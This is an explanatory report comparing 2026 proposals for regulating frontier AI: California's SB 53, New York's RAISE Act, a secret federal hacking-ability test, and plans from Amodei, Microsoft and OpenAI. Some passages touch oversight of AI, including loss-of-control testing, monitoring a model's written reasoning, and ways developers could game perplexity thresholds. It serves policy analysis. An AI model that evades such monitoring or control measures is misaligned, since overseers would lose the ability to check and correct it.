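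SB 53 also sets no common threshold. For example, two developers' models might both score 55% on the same test of how much a model helps with biological weapons. The first developer has published a threshold of 50% and promised to hold back any model above it until filters are ready. The second has promised only safeguards "appropriate to the risk". If both release their models without filters, California can fine the first up to $1 million for breaking its framework, but would struggle to show that the second had broken its own. The law therefore gives developers a reason to make vague commitments. However, it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which limits how safe a developer can claim a dangerous model is.

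Companies have responded by writing separate documents for the law. According to TensorFeed, Anthropic published a *Frontier Compliance Framework* in December 2025 and kept its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as a voluntary document. OpenAI followed in May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which says that the voluntary *Preparedness Framework* may define catastrophic risk differently. A company's announcement that a model has crossed a threshold in its voluntary policy may therefore have no direct effect under SB 53. A company can still weaken its legal framework, but it has to publish and explain the change, so TensorFeed is right that companies can't quietly walk these documents back.

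### The Carnegie report and New York's law

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, examined California's SB 53 in November 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as a response to an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may entrench bad rules, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. The law relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and it gives public bodies ways to check their claims. California's experience can inform stricter rules later.

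According to the report, SB 53 is a critical first step, but California still has to strengthen the organisations that evaluate models, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The state also has to decide how much detail frameworks must include and which companies the rules should cover.

So far, the law relies more on trusting developers than on verifying what they say. A developer must describe how it uses outside testers, but it doesn't have to let them test any particular model, and California doesn't run tests under the law. Some of the report's contributors have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI or the California office that receives the summaries, which is a reason to be somewhat cautious about the report's favourable overall verdict, but less so about the gaps it identifies.

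New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and closely follows California's approach, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident instead of 15 days. Fines can reach $3 million for repeated violations. The legislature first passed a version that would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that removed the ban, so New York, like California, mainly holds developers to their own frameworks. Illinois has adopted a similar approach, according to Singer, Ziosi and colleagues.

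### The federal tests of hacking ability

The federal programme began with an executive order in early June 2026 that asked companies to share previews of powerful models with the government before public release (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Officials finished the testing framework by the 1 August deadline. It covers only cybersecurity, and companies can decline to take part (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). According to The Yeshiva World's *AI OVERSIGHT*, the government wants to know whether models can find vulnerabilities and break into outside networks, and it planned to ask OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for their most advanced ones.

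The White House would not disclose the contents of its AI testing framework, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the testing metrics were also undisclosed. In September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the government had still not released the document.

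| Question | What is public |
|---|---|
| Who tests? | The government. The headline of one Russian report names the National Security Agency |
| When? | Before public release |
| For how long? | The same headline mentions 30 days, without making clear what they cover |
| Against what standard? | Secret |
| What follows a bad result? | Secret, though companies take part voluntarily |

The Russian report is Antipov (2026), *Секретные тесты АНБ, закрытый доступ и 30 дней в тени* ("Secret NSA tests, closed access and 30 days in the shadows"). A headline is weak evidence for either detail. If testers do get 30 days with a model, that is about 21 working days, close to the example in the European Code.

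The secrecy also makes it hard to tell which tests have taken place under the framework. GPT-5.6, which OpenAI first released to a small group at the government's request, came out in June, before officials had finished writing the framework. Astra is more likely to have been tested under it, because OpenAI said in August that government agencies would test the model and released it in September. But a government test of Astra would not by itself show that anyone had applied the framework, because agencies had tested models before it existed. For example, OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* credits the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and its British counterpart with tests that led to concrete improvements in OpenAI's systems.

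The government has good reasons to keep the tasks secret. Developers could train their models on published tasks, and publishing realistic attacks on important networks might reveal weaknesses to real attackers. These reasons don't apply to the threshold. The government could announce that it will warn a company if a model breaks into three of ten protected networks, without naming the networks or the methods. It could also publish how long testers had, which tools the model could use and how hard the testers tried to elicit its abilities. OpenAI says evaluations increasingly need to disclose these details. Without them, a company could call its model "government-tested" whether the testing was an afternoon of simple exercises or a month of expert work.

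### Amodei's proposed assessments and waiting period

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a much broader federal law on 30 November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He wants to slow development enough to make it safe, but rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He sets out five principles for legislation.

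*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes the plan. Companies would assess risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other areas of national security. The government could block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Evaluators would work inside every frontier company with "roughly employee-like access". The last two principles would limit how fast AI can improve AI and how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

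An assessment at the start of training has to rely on forecasts because there is no finished model to test. The next assessment would come when staff start using the model, possibly months later. Evaluators inside the company could test checkpoints between the two assessments, but only if their terms cover capability tests, which most of OpenAI's current pilots don't.

Amodei suggests limiting how fast AI improves AI through a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company couldn't use a significantly more capable model to help build its successors. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version. It also delayed training its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 100 staff are moving to safety work.

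Critics doubt that the wait would slow progress much. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested it in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals wouldn't provide that much time. Their figures depend on one model of how AI research speeds up, but their explanation for the small effect is convincing.

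The wait could still be useful for testing. Sixty days include about 43 working days, enough for several rounds of agent tests before the model starts to influence its successors. Anthropic's 14 days include only ten working days, about what METR needs for one evaluation if nothing goes wrong. But a waiting period ends on a fixed date even if the tests are unfinished. It would work better if the company also had to rule out specified dangers before using the model for research.

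Someone also has to decide when a model is "significantly" more capable. To prevent a series of small upgrades from bypassing the wait, lawmakers could require each model to be compared with the last one that went through it, as Anthropic's 2024 policy did for its full assessments.

### Microsoft's compulsory tests before release

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), published in December, proposes that the law require government tests of models at the "true frontier" before release. Companies would also test their own models, and qualified third parties would assess them, with more outside scrutiny as the risk grows. Microsoft argues that the most advanced models need direct public scrutiny because their abilities may be new and because governments hold sensitive data that companies lack.

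Tests before release don't cover models that a company keeps internal. Microsoft partly addresses these models in a separate proposal for "graduated boundaries" on autonomous AI research, which would tighten safeguards and limits as models become more capable and independent. The proposal would also give governments, in advance, the power to require more information, tests or monitoring, and in serious cases to restrict a developer's access to computing power.

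This sequence would let regulators respond to an unclear result by ordering another month of monitoring, which would be easier than blocking the model. If they could only approve or block it, they would be under heavy pressure to approve it. However, the plan's executive summary doesn't define the "true frontier" or give a score at which any of the limits would apply. Microsoft leaves the standards to governments.

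### OpenAI's shared thresholds

OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day as Amodei's proposal. In it, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and developers would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the post doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

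OpenAI wants to measure progress partly by perplexity, which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed eight days earlier. A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If it gives the correct tokens probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, … *p*ₙ, its log-perplexity is the average of −ln *p*, so a lower figure means better prediction. Assuming the published figures use natural logarithms, the table converts them into the typical probability the model gives to the correct token.

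| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

The figures come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that better prediction underlies most advances in AI, so the measure could inform shared safety standards. He doesn't know which abilities will appear in the last range, and says developers may not be testing for them yet. He proposes that developers agree not to cross a first limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

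Perplexity is useful for deciding when to test because a developer can measure it easily throughout pre-training and forecast it well from smaller models. It also reflects both better algorithms and more computation. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR staff member who for this reason thinks perplexity is much better than computation alone, but is unsure that it is the right measure for pacing development.

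Perplexity is a poor measure of whether a particular model is dangerous, because it doesn't show which harms the model could contribute to. Like effective compute, it also misses later training. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) describes an example that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave in a reply to OpenAI on 4 December. GPT-4o and o1 both have a log-perplexity of about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of ability, a difference that arose after pre-training. Kaplan warns that if developers agree to limit only pre-training, they will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Pachocki's proposal refers to perplexity "and other measurements", so the limits could also cover reinforcement learning, but OpenAI hasn't said how.

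Comparing companies is difficult too. Each measures perplexity on its own private code, and Davidmanheim notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with −ln *p* totaling 900 for each. If one developer divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, their scores per token are 0.90 and 0.72. With a limit at 0.75, only the second would have to stop.

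Dividing by the number of characters would remove this problem, and an independent body could keep a common set of unpublished test text. But developers normally want a low perplexity, and a limit would give those near it a reason to want a higher one. A developer could leave some good code out of pre-training to stay above the limit, then teach the model the same skills later.

Perplexity would therefore work better as a trigger for tests than as a limit on development. Developers could agree to run a full set of dangerous-capability tests each time perplexity fell by 0.02, which would mean three rounds as it went from 0.76 to 0.70. They could also test at set intervals to catch improvements from later training.

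### How the plans compare

| Plan | Who tests | When | Threshold | What follows a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The developer | By release, with regular summaries on internal use | The developer's own | What its framework promises, with fines for breaking it |
| Federal framework | The government, if the company agrees | Before release | Secret | Secret |
| Amodei | Government agencies or licensed testers | Assessments at the start of training and internal use | "Unacceptable risk", with no score | The government can block release, training or internal use |
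| Microsoft | The government, alongside companies and third parties | Before release | For governments to set | Graduated limits |
| OpenAI, November | No tester named | Before passing each threshold | Perplexity and other measures, with no number for the first limit | Developers wait for better safeguards |

None of the three companies names a score at which a model would have to stop. OpenAI comes closest, because it names a measure and publishes its own results. But its range of 0.68 to 0.70 is a forecast, not a proposed limit. Only Amodei gives a number of days, but it is a wait before certain uses, not a minimum time for testing. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls OpenAI's principles "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits." That is fair to the post as it stands, but a condition tied to monitoring could become a real limit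 if the companies agreed in advance on a test of whether monitoring still works.

The plans also differ on who would decide whether a model is released. In June, OpenAI proposed a federal body that could assess models and recommend safeguards but not block their release, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *OpenAI's Federal AI Blueprint*. By September it was asking Congress for capability tiers, independent assessment and evaluation before deployment. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* compares these measures to the EU's AI Act. Amodei would let the government block a model, but only through a defined administrative process, to avoid secret or arbitrary decisions. The present federal framework shows why he asks for this. If officials could block a release under a standard only they had seen, a company could not prepare for the test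 or contest the result.

### Regulatory capture and other objections

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", a term for rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain, Axios reported in December. Large developers can afford testers, lawyers and delays more easily than small ones, and a speed limit on the whole industry could protect whichever company is ahead when it starts. An analyst named Gogia, quoted by longform.social on OpenAI's proposals, similarly says that the largest developers help define the thresholds and audit templates that others then have to follow.

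Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, criticises Amodei from the other direction. He agrees that regulation should change companies' incentives, but objects to letting the industry police itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. OpenAI's position also invites suspicion, because it supports some state bills while Brockman personally funds a political group that campaigns against state AI rules.

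Amodei replies that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, because one company that defects can put everyone at risk. He also wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they comply. A company that wanted regulation mainly as a shield would be unlikely to ask for either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with both points, although he considers Anthropic's own safety standards woefully inadequate. Lawmakers can also exempt small developers from the heaviest duties, as they did in SB 53.

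The charge is stronger for thresholds. The plans don't specify them, so someone will have to set them later, and the companies have most of the data and many of the experts. A regulator could reduce their influence by publishing draft thresholds for comment, using evaluators who don't depend on the companies for money, and setting the threshold scores before it tests the next model.

Another common objection is that American rules would help China catch up. Amodei would combine such rules with stronger controls on exports of chips and chip-making equipment, limits on Chinese access to data centres abroad, and better protection of model weights. These measures could preserve some of the American lead, but they would have to offset the delay caused by the rules, which is more plausible for a few weeks of testing than for a long slowdown.

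Any of these plans would also have to become law despite the president's opposition. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the administration to veto any AI regulation that passes, and that a veto-proof bipartisan majority is possible but unlikely. If a veto stood, developers in the United States would still face mainly state laws that hold them to thresholds they set themselves.
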